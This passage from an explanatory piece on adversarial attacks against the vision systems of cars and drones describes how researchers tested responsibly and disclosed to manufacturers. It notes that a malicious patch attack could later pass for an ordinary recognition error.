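Researchers ran all four tests on commercial systems, and none documents a malicious attack. Wang and colleagues tested on an empty rooftop, hid their patches from public roads and informed the manufacturers. Xie and colleagues also informed the drone makers, and point out that someone followed by a stalker's drone might use such an umbrella in self-defence. A malicious attack on a road could be hard to recognise afterwards. In a car's records, a missed stop sign looks much like an ordinary recognition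 error, especially if the attacker removed the patch and the car stored neither the camera image nor the uncertainty estimate.
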